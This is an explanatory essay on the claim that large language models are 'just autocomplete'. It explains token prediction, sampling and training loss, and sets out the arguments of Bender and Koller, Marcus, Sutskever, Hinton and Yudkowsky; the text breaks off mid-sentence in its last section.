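# The "autocomplete" critique of large language models and the replies of those who expect advanced AI to be dangerous

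## What it means to say that a language model only predicts text

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and since 2019 people have argued over what follows from that description. Critics liken the models to autocomplete, the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word. They argue that a program that only predicts text understands nothing, can produce nothing new, and owes its alarming reputation to salesmanship. People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous, possibly catastrophically so, reply with arguments about what predicting text requires and with evidence of what the models do. The two sides largely agree on how the models work and disagree mostly about what one can conclude from it.

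### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are single tokens, because English dominates the training text. Words in other languages are split more often. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

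The model takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The textbook's example uses a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The model outputs only that list. A second, much simpler piece of software picks one token from it, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random according to the listed probabilities. In this case, "all" has a 44% chance of being picked. If it is, the software adds "all" to the end of the context and runs the model again, which produces a new list where "the" has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response. Answering a question works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The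 Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes probable.

If the software always picks the most likely token, the text comes out generic and repetitive. If it samples exactly according to the model's probabilities, it sooner or later picks one of the many rare tokens, which are each very unlikely but together common enough to spoil a sentence. Engineers therefore lower a setting called temperature, which shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

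### A model that only counts

The simplest language models are tables of counts. Jurafsky and Martin build one from three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". For each word, they count which words come right after it, treating the start and end of a sentence as words too.

| Current word | What follows it, with counts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | I 2, Sam 1 | 0.67, 0.33 |
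| I | am 2, do 1 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| am | Sam 1, (end) 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Sam | I 1, (end) 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| do, not, like, green, eggs, and, ham | one follower each | 1 |

In the table, the most likely word after "I" is "am". After "am", "Sam" and the end of the sentence are equally likely. From the start of a sentence, the model can generate "I am Sam I am", with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 27. That sentence does not appear in the corpus, which will matter when we discuss the claim that language models can only recombine.

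Phone autocomplete can work the same way, with a longer memory and more text. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) describes keyboard models that hold no more than 1.5 million short word sequences, since the software has to fit in a phone's memory and respond at once. Google's keyboard, Gboard, used to draw its suggestions from such counts, according to *Security and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (2020). By 2022 the predictor was a small neural network with a dictionary of 9,502 words, according to *Two Models are Better than One*, which examines a model extracted from the app. So "autocomplete" can mean two rather different programs, and the neural network is much closer to a large language model than the word counts are.

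### A context that has never occurred before

A table of counts gives zero probability to any pair of words that doesn't appear in the text it was built from. In the toy corpus "green" is always followed by "eggs", so "green ham" gets a probability of zero. Using more of the preceding words to predict the next one makes the generated text more coherent but makes this problem worse. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and use a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ different four-word sequences, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. Only six continuations of "It cannot be" occur in his works, and Jurafsky and Martin's four-word model produces "It cannot be but so", which appears word for word in *King John*. The simplest fix is to add one to every count. This removes the zeros, but it gives "green ham" the same probability as "green not".

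To handle an unseen context, a neural network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers or more. Training adjusts these lists so that tokens that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists. "Hard" and "difficult" both occur near "decision" and "steep hill", so their lists become similar. The network then combines all the lists in the context through many layers of arithmetic, governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, fitted to over 15 trillion tokens of text. The network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 from the earlier example.

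Since *e* to any power is positive, no token gets a probability of zero. More importantly, a network can continue a context that never appeared in its training text. If it was trained on many sentences about hard climbs, it can continue one about a difficult climb, because the two contexts reach its later layers as nearly the same numbers. The network computes its answer to a new context, so an engineer can't look it up in advance as they could with a table. Nobody wrote that computation by hand, and working out what it is has become a research field of its own.

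### What training rewards

During pretraining, the first stage, the network reads a very large body of text and at each position assigns probabilities to the next token. The software then checks the token that really comes next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln(probability assigned to the true next token)

The loss is 0.105 when the model gives the true token a probability of 0.9, 0.693 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes raise it the most. The training software averages the loss over many positions, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process on more text. It always supplies the real preceding words, even where the network gave other words a higher probability.

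Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, is the number of equally likely words among which the model might as well be guessing. Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities for models that predict from word counts, fitted to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On new text from the same newspaper, perplexity was 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word, and 109 for one that uses the previous two words.

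Counting and neural training have the same target. For any model that sees only one previous word, the ratios in the toy table are the numbers that minimise the loss on those three sentences. The autocomplete comparison is therefore right about the target of pretraining, but the loss does not specify how a system with 405 billion parameters reaches that target.

Pretraining yields a base model, which does little except continue text. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining but applies only to the response tokens. Next, people, or sometimes other models, choose the better of two responses, and reinforcement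 learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high score, makes responses like the chosen one more probable. The last stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers. At that point no human text supplies a "true next token", and it is disputed whether "next-token predictor" is still the right name. When the finished model runs, it still turns a context into a list of probabilities, one token at a time.

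### Four claims in one slogan

*GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023), a short blog post about OpenAI's model GPT-3, is a fair example of how the slogan is used. The blogger considers GPT-3 nowhere near smart, but allows that such models may lead to more general AI and warns that they threaten democracy through misinformation. Many people who use the same phrase would reject the last two claims.

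People use the phrase "only predicts text" to make at least four claims. The mechanism claim is that a language model works only by predicting the next token. The understanding claim is that such a model has no grasp of what its words mean. The ceiling claim is that it can only recombine its training text, and so cannot produce new results or exceed its human sources. The hype claim is that talk of very powerful or very dangerous AI is marketing or distraction. People often argue as though each claim implied the next, but none of them does.

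Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, separates the bare model, which maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities, from the chatbot that engineers build around it. The mechanism claim is true of the bare model. Shanahan had earlier written that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction", and he now wishes he had written "cast as". The new wording is more accurate. Nearly any task can be presented as a text to continue, but that doesn't settle what it takes to continue the text well.

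The word "just" in "just predicts text" is harder to defend. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that one could equally call the model just a number cruncher. Hardly anyone stops at that description, so those who stop at token prediction need to give a reason. The paper also compares language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers began to rework it as one. Later training similarly reworks a text predictor into a tool for answering questions. This seems right about the product's purpose, but it does not answer a critic who only means to describe how the model produces each token, and it does not show that the product understands the questions.

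Concluding that language models understand nothing because they only predict text requires the further premise that nothing that works by predicting the next token can grasp meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that this premise is obvious, since a next-word predictor might in principle be a user of meaning. They also distinguish the claim that models predict the next word from the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, because real parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats it as a fallacy to deny that a system has some cognitive capacity merely because its operations can be described in deflationary terms. The same reasoning would rule out cognitive capacities in brains, since neurons only pass signals to one another.

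A critic can supply a better premise, for instance that meaning requires contact with the things words refer to. Shanahan gives the case of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can go and look, but a simple chatbot cannot, so he hesitates to speak of its beliefs. He hesitates less as engineers add cameras, web access and robot bodies, even though a next-token predictor may still be at the core of each of these systems. On his account, whether we can speak of a system's beliefs depends mostly on its contact with the world and very little on its mechanism. Jurafsky and Martin lean the other way and hold that a model can learn some aspects of meaning from text alone, from which words occur together. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that arguments against minds in language models tend to assume the point at issue. That is a fair complaint about many of them, though an unstated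 premise may still be true.

Some critics conclude that because language models don't understand anything, they can't produce new or better-than-human results. This follows only if such results require understanding, which is false as a general rule. A pocket calculator can multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and chess programs beat every human player. The critic's best answer is that arithmetic and chess have fixed rules and science does not. That may be true, but it is a claim about what discovery requires, and it has to be tested against what the models produce.

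"Recombine" also needs a definition. The toy table recombined its corpus into a sentence that was not there, and any mathematical proof is a recombination of familiar symbols. Unless the critic specifies which pieces are being recombined (words, phrases, or whole arguments), the ceiling claim excludes either nothing or almost everything. If new results require understanding, a single clear case of a new result from a language model would also show that the model understands. The critic would then have to give up either that premise or the claim that language models lack understanding.

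Some critics leave aside whether language models understand text and argue that, because a model only predicts human text, it can at best equal the humans who wrote it. This argument assumes that predicting a text never takes more ability than writing it. People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous have directly disputed that assumption.

The step from this limit to the conclusion that the danger is hype rests on two assumptions. The first is that a system which only recombines what people have already written cannot be very dangerous, and the second is that its output remains only text. But old fraud scripts still work on new victims, and the misinformation that worried the blogger in 2023 requires no original ideas. Jurafsky and Martin also describe agents, systems in which engineers add actions such as a web search to the set of tokens the model can output, so that choosing a token starts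 another program. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that if everyone took language models for mere next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat. That accurately describes how the slogan reassures people, but the inference has a gap, because a system that carries out the chosen tokens might cause harm even though a list of probabilities does not.

The other premise is that those who overstate the power of AI do so to sell it or to draw attention away from something else. But a false forecast can be sincere, and a company can advertise a power that its product really has, so the hype claim needs its own evidence about who gives the warnings, what they stand to gain, and whether they act as if they believe them.

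## 2019 to 2021: the origin of the critique and the "stochastic parrots" paper

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. When the prompt was a sentence about Legolas and Gimli advancing on a band of orcs, GPT-2 wrote a battle and a victory speech, and brought in Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, none of which were in the prompt. But the passage was inconsistent. Gimli had been in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it, and there seemed to be two Rings.

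Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, discussed the sample in the Slate Star Codex post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019). He argued that modelling language requires modelling the world, and that GPT-2 had gained a rudimentary understanding of its subjects by learning which words go together. He also compared its writing to a dream, in which the outline of the story stays the same but the details change.

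### Pattern matching in programs and in people

A machine learning researcher disagreed with Alexander, writing that GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet and gives back a slightly unappetizing slurry. Alexander published his answer on 19 February 2019, and SSC Podcast (2019) released a reading of it two days later. He accepted the description but thought that people also blend what they have read, only more finely. In his example, a careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, a more careful one swaps some words, and a still more careful one rebuilds the sentence. The most careful plagiarist understands the idea well enough to put it in any words, and nobody calls that plagiarism.

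Alexander (2019), in *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, considered an extreme case of the ceiling claim using P ≠ NP, a famous unproved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. He imagined a model with near-infinite training text and computing power that was extremely good at predicting the next step of any proof. He guessed that the simplest program able to do this would contain something with the same structure as mathematics itself. Given the prompt "P != NP", the model might predict, step by step, a proof that nobody had found, while still being a pattern matcher.

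This shows that calling a system a "pattern matcher" doesn't by itself limit what it can do. It doesn't show how far GPT-2's methods would get with realistic computing power, since a program with near-infinite computing power could also try every possible proof in turn. Alexander's evidence about the actual GPT-2 was more modest. It had small skills that nobody had taught it separately, such as counting from one to five or turning a phrase into its acronym.

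A chess experiment the following year provided evidence for both sides. At Alexander's suggestion, the writer Gwern Branwen and his collaborator Shawn Presser trained GPT-2 on games written in chess notation, so that predicting the next piece of text meant predicting the next move. Alexander describes playing against it in Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*. GPT-2 handled the opening well, though nobody had told it that the notation described a board. It then lost its queen. Alexander's clumsy moves happened to resemble a standard opening, and GPT-2 gave the standard reply, which was a blunder in that position. The researcher's description would lead one to expect this kind of mistake.

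### Marcus and the word "autocomplete"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, made the most detailed early case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He praised its fluency and its ability to stick to a topic, then tested whether it could keep track of what its sentences described. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. It gave a total of 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. It completed "I grew up in Rome. I speak fluent" with "Italian", but answered "Creole" for someone who grew up in Mykonos. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark that Marcus had built. He compared it to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked almost entirely by matching keywords, and concluded that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better and merely had a larger database.

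Marcus was also answering Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one component of comprehension. Shakespeare's audience can't have predicted that he would compare his subject to a summer's day, yet they understood him. This shows that people can understand without predicting, which doesn't contradict Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction requires understanding. Marcus's trophy example is more relevant to that claim. Predicting that a number comes next is easy, but predicting the right number requires something equivalent to counting, and GPT-2 could do only the first.

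OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it for *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and called its method a massive act of cutting and pasting.

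Marcus and Davis also reported that GPT-3 picked the right answer when they recast the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They argued that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but a weaker reason to say that it has no information about grape juice, since something in the model produced the right answer once the question was clear.

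Their prompts also can't show how often GPT-3 fails, because Marcus and Davis selected them for failure, though the failures themselves are real. In notes published with the full set of prompts, they explained that they had designed them to be hard, tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones the game handled well, keeping no record of them. Branwen and others gave GPT-3 the prompts Marcus had used against GPT-2 and found that it handled them well.

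In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander later described a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, lists trivial tasks that a new model fails and says they require true intelligence, a bigger model then does them, and the critics find new tasks. Marcus's reply, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, was that GPT-3 was indeed better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. That position is consistent, but if a model can pass each test and still have the problem, the tests were never good evidence for the problem, and Marcus needs an argument that doesn't rest on lists of mistakes.

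It isn't clear who first used "autocomplete" as a criticism. The comparison was in print by October 2019, when The New Yorker (2019) used it without criticism in an article on predictive text that invited readers, at the end of each section, to see what an AI predicted would come next. By 2022 Marcus was using the word as a criticism. In Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI* he called GPT-3 "an autocomplete system", like the one on a phone, and added that a parrot wasn't a bad metaphor either. He attributed its fluency to the amount of text it was trained on, since almost anything one can think of has already come up in a trillion words, and a system can therefore do a lot by mimicry.

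### Form, meaning and an octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offered an argument that doesn't depend on lists of mistakes. It grew out of a long exchange on Twitter in 2018, which *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces back to a single blog post. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way, even in principle, to learn its meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as

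M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker wants to get across or bring about. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. "Open the window!" is a string of characters, and its intent involves an actual window. Between the two stands conventional meaning, which is whatever an expression contributes in every context, and this too must connect to things outside language. A text corpus contains members of E. It doesn't contain the pairs, so Bender and Koller conclude that no quantity of text lets a system learn the relation.

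In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He has never seen either island and knows no English, but he is very good at statistics. He learns to predict how B will reply to A and notices that some words occur in similar contexts and can often replace one another. One day he cuts the cable and begins answering A himself.

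O handles small talk well, because most of it serves to keep people company and a reply only has to fit the conversation. He can even produce new sentences of the kind B used to write. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and couldn't build it. But he may have noticed that those words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied, because she assumes that a person wrote the reply and supplies its meaning herself. Later an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller write that he would fail the test at this point if the bear hadn't eaten A before she noticed the deception.

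Bender and Koller make the same point with two simpler examples. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without inputs, outputs or a compiler, and then asked to run a program. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that both tests are absurdly unfair but say that this is their point, because someone who knows Java can run programs and someone who knows English can talk about pictures. They add that children don't learn language from form alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room but not from recordings.

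On this account GPT-2's problem is its training data, and pairing text with images or interaction could help. Marcus agreed that GPT-2 understood nothing, but he rejected this explanation. He thought it absurd to blame GPT-2's failures on its having seen only text, since people can infer a whole story from six words about unworn baby shoes. In his view GPT-2 lacked structure that people are born with, including ways of representing objects, time and causes.

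### Replies to the octopus

Bender and Koller had tried the bear prompt on GPT-2, whose answer began "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2020, Branwen tried the paper's bear and arithmetic prompts on GPT-3 and reported much better results. A model like GPT-3 has an advantage over O, who overheard two people chatting, because its training text from the web includes a lot of advice about bears.

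Bender and Koller had foreseen this reply and held that the amount of text makes no difference. People constantly have new things to communicate, they argued, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O doesn't have to memorise them, since in Bender and Koller's own story he generalises from coconuts to mangoes, much as a neural network does with an unfamiliar context. Bender and Koller also make two claims that are easy to confuse. The claim that O doesn't understand follows from their definition of meaning, but the claim that this must sooner or later show in what he writes is a prediction, and GPT-3's answers count against it.

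Bender and Koller themselves came close to separating the question of whether language models understand from the question of what they can do. Some programs had learned to translate between languages from separate bodies of text in each, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They proposed instead that accurate translation might not require understanding. That proposal protects the claim about understanding but gives up much of what people wanted it for, which was a limit on what the models can do.

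Bender and Koller also concede that a learner could acquire Java's meaning from the unit tests in GitHub code, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Unit tests are short programs that specify which output a function should give for which input, and Bender and Koller call learning from them partial grounding. But ordinary web text is full of similar material, such as worked sums, recipes that describe the result, and questions followed by answers. The argument is strongest against a system that has seen only pure form, and it is hard to say whether that describes any large language model. Experiments, rather than a definition of meaning, are needed to find out whether a network can learn to use such clues without help from its developers.

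Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged the critique's definition of meaning in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They hold that much of meaning comes from how concepts relate to one another, which they call conceptual role. Nobody has ever pointed at a unicorn, for example, yet people know that it has one horn. If meaning consists in such relations, a model could learn a good part of it from text. On this view, finding out whether a model has done so requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, as researchers later began to do, because its architecture, training data and training goal cannot settle the question.

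Bender and Koller in effect answer that relations among words are only a deeper kind of syntax. They define meaning as a link to something that isn't language, so a system of relations without such a link doesn't count, however rich it is. Yet they accept that models learn "some reflection of meaning" that is very useful in applications. The remaining disagreement is whether to call that reflection understanding. Piantadosi and Hill seem to me more convincing about abstract words and reasoning, and Bender and Koller more convincing about the coconut, since O still couldn't pick one out of a pile.

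### What the "stochastic parrots" paper warned about

In March 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper defines a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using information about how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The last phrase restates the conclusion of the octopus paper. The claim that models stitch sequences together is an additional one about how they work, and is closer to Marcus and Davis's cutting and pasting. The octopus argument doesn't support it, since the octopus, O, writes new sentences without understanding them.

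The definition takes up a small part of the paper. Most of the paper concerns harm, starting with the emissions and expense of training. The four authors cite an estimate that training one model and searching for its best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about five tonnes a year. They point out that people in the Maldives may lose their homes to rising seas while the models mainly serve speakers of English. The expense also shuts out researchers without rich backers.

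"Stochastic Parrots" then argues that large collections of web text over-represent the people who write most online. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, and surveys found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. A model trained on such text absorbs its slurs and stereotypes, and the collection is too large for anyone to check. The paper recommends that developers put more effort into choosing and documenting their data before they build larger models.

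The remaining danger comes from readers, who see fluent text and assume that somebody meant something by it, as A did with the octopus. A blog essay from the GPT-2 period, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, shows how easily this happens. In a well-known GPT-2 sample about the discovery of unicorns, the animals have one distinctive horn in one sentence and four in the next, and a reader who is skimming doesn't notice. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a case where such a mistake had consequences. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper also warns that extremists could use language models to produce recruiting material in bulk.

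"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which gave critics their best-known phrase, warns that a system without understanding can be dangerous, partly because its text is fluent and nobody is accountable for it. The paper is concerned with harms to particular people that had already begun, and it doesn't discuss catastrophe. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected that it overlooked those present harms.

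### From a paper to a slogan

The paper became famous before it was published because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led the team on the ethics of AI. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied that if the company couldn't explain the request, she would plan to resign after a transition period. On 2 December Google told her it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her, and many of its employees protested. Mitchell signed the published version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

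People then began to use the phrase in the title without reference to the rest of the paper. In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". His post makes the same point as Alexander's 2019 reply, and it too addresses only the comparison with people, not carbon, slurs or false arrests. The American Dialect Society included the phrase in its Word of the Year vote for 2023, in a category for words related to AI. By then many people used it simply to mean that chatbots understand nothing, and some took it as an insult.

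### Which parts need a model trained on text alone

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They say their argument doesn't apply to systems that also learn from data linking language to something else. GPT-2 and GPT-3 as first released come close to fitting the definition, but the chatbots that followed don't, because they were also trained on people's judgements of their answers, and often on images. A judgement that one answer serves a request better than another gives some information about what the person wanted, which is the kind of evidence the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacked.

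The impossibility argument therefore hardly applies to current chatbots, though this doesn't show that they understand. Bender and Koller allow only that a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that its data represent what speakers intend, and how much of that intent a thumbs-up represents is debatable. But a critic who cites the octopus thought experiment against a current chatbot needs a separate argument that the extra training adds too little for the chatbot to learn meaning.

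Marcus blames the design of the networks, so his objection doesn't depend on text-only training. Whether it holds depends on what later systems can do. The claim that models stitch together pieces of their training text also concerns what happens inside them, and training on images or human ratings neither confirms nor refutes it.

The warnings about cost and bias apply to any model that needs a great deal of computing power and learns from unchecked text. The warning about readers depends partly on whether the model understands what it writes. If it did, readers who assumed so would be right, but they could still trust it too much. A fluent answer may be wrong whether or not the model understood the question, and as the writing improves, readers see fewer obvious mistakes, such as GPT-2's four-horned unicorns, that would put them on guard.

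## 2022 and 2023: the reply that predicting text can demand more than human ability

One version of the ceiling claim holds that a text predictor can at best equal its human sources. In 2022 and 2023, several people who build AI systems or warn about them replied that prediction is harder than this claim implies. Some argued that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and argued that predicting text can require more ability than the writer had.

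### Sutskever's detective novel

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever recorded a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) describes the conversation, and Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) provides a transcript. Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit, so the next word is the culprit's name.

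A model that has learned only how such scenes usually go can predict that a name comes next. If there are eight suspects and it gives each the same probability, its loss on that word is ln 8, or 2.08. A model that has kept track of the clues and gives the culprit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. Sutskever concluded that a network that gets better at predicting such words also understands the text better. Marcus's trophy puzzle also depends on the difference between knowing how a kind of text usually goes and keeping track of what happens in it. Marcus used that difference to show what GPT-2 lacked, while Sutskever used it to explain why better prediction would provide it.

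The example is weaker as evidence about actual models. The culprit's name is one word in a long book, and for a famous novel the training text probably includes summaries that give away the ending, so a model could get the name right from memory. Pretraining rewards reasoning about the clues, but a network may learn an easier method that predicts the name equally well.

Sutskever also described text as "a projection of the world". To predict text well, he argued, a network has to represent some of the process that produced it. He pointed out that networks trained only on text still place red closer to orange than to blue. He thought this was because visual facts leak into text slowly, and networks make up for the slowness by reading trillions of words, while a person hears about a billion in a lifetime. Bender and Koller could answer that an ordering of colour words is still a relation among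 words, but the example does show that text carries information about things its reader has never seen.

A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever said that it is hard to define understanding for a neural network but very easy to measure its prediction error. OpenAI therefore optimises prediction to get understanding. That is a sensible engineering policy, but it assumes that better prediction brings understanding, which critics dispute.

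### Hinton and "the only way"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's models possible, accepts the word "autocomplete" but rejects what critics infer from it. R&D World reports that he distinguishes older autocomplete, which suggests "chips" after "fish and" because the phrase is common, from a neural network that uses features of the whole context. Hinton thinks people do something similar to what the network does. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he told the writer Joshua Rothman that choosing the next word of a sentence involves more or less everything a person has ever learned, and that Rothman was "just an auto-complete device" himself.

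Hinton argues that anyone who wants to be really good at predicting the next word has to understand what is being said, because "That's the only way". In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he supported this with a riddle he had devised for GPT-4. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 recommended repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. It added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources and might leave the colours mismatched, a problem Hinton said he hadn't thought of. The answer is good, but one riddle can't establish how reliably GPT-4 reasons.

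The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to Hinton's words "the only way". In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, Gelman (2023) writes that much of what he says in research meetings is itself a kind of autocomplete. A colleague's problem reminds him of something, he says it, and it often helps. Careful logical reasoning feels different to him, and he has to switch it on. He therefore doubts that training a system to continue text well forces it to understand. A commenter on the post asked how Hinton could know that there was no other way, and added that one could equally start from the premise that ChatGPT doesn't understand and conclude, from how well it predicts, that understanding isn't necessary.

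Gelman's experience is evidence against Hinton's claim when many replies would do, as in a friendly meeting. It is weaker evidence against Sutskever's example of the last page of a detective novel, where only one name is right. But the reader's objection still holds, because Hinton offers no argument that rules out other methods.

### Yudkowsky's cases

Yudkowsky, who has worked since the early 2000s on how to keep powerful AI from causing a catastrophe, posted *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023. Its argument depends on the difference between writing a realistic text and predicting a particular one. Anything a person writes is human text, but a predictor has to assign high probability to the exact words that person chose.

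Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone who writes "2021 = 43 × 47" can choose 43 and 47 first and then do one multiplication. A model reads from left to right, so it gets 2021 first and has to predict 43. The simplest method is to try dividing by each prime in turn. The smaller factor can't be larger than the square root of 2021, about 44.96, so there are fourteen primes to try, and only the last, 43, works.

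For simplicity, suppose each number is one token. A model that has learned the format but can't factorise might spread its probability evenly over the fourteen primes, for a loss of ln 14, or 2.64. A model that factorises and gives 43 a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. As the primes get larger, predicting such a line becomes much harder than writing it. A laptop multiplies two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky says that GPT models obviously won't learn to predict such lines for large primes, but his point is that predicting a text can take more ability than its writer had.

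His example of hashes works in the same way. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. Computing a hash is quick, but the only known way to reverse a good hash function is to guess texts until one fits. Eight random lowercase letters have 26⁸ possible combinations, or about 209 billion. A person who publishes a list of hashes next to the original texts computes each hash once, and a forger who only had to make such a list look real could do the same. A model that has to predict each text after seeing its hash must recover the text from the hash.

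Scientific papers are a more ordinary example. A researcher runs an experiment and writes down what happened, but a model predicting the results section has to anticipate the outcome. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a similar example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors record the histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand, such as a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. To predict "fever" accurately for patient after patient, a model needs something like a theory of the disease. This seems to me the strongest of the cases, because a model can improve at it gradually, whereas a half-finished factorisation is useless.

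Yudkowsky's last main case is human error. Suppose a schoolchild always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, and so writes 52 − 38 = 26. The child makes this mistake without trying, but a model that predicts 26 must have learned the child's habit, and may also be able to work out that the right answer is 14. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and reproduce them when she plays that person. She wouldn't necessarily make those errors herself.

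### Why training doesn't stop at human level

The slope of the loss shows how hard training still pushes a network to improve. If the network gives the true next token a probability of *p*, the slope with respect to that token's score is

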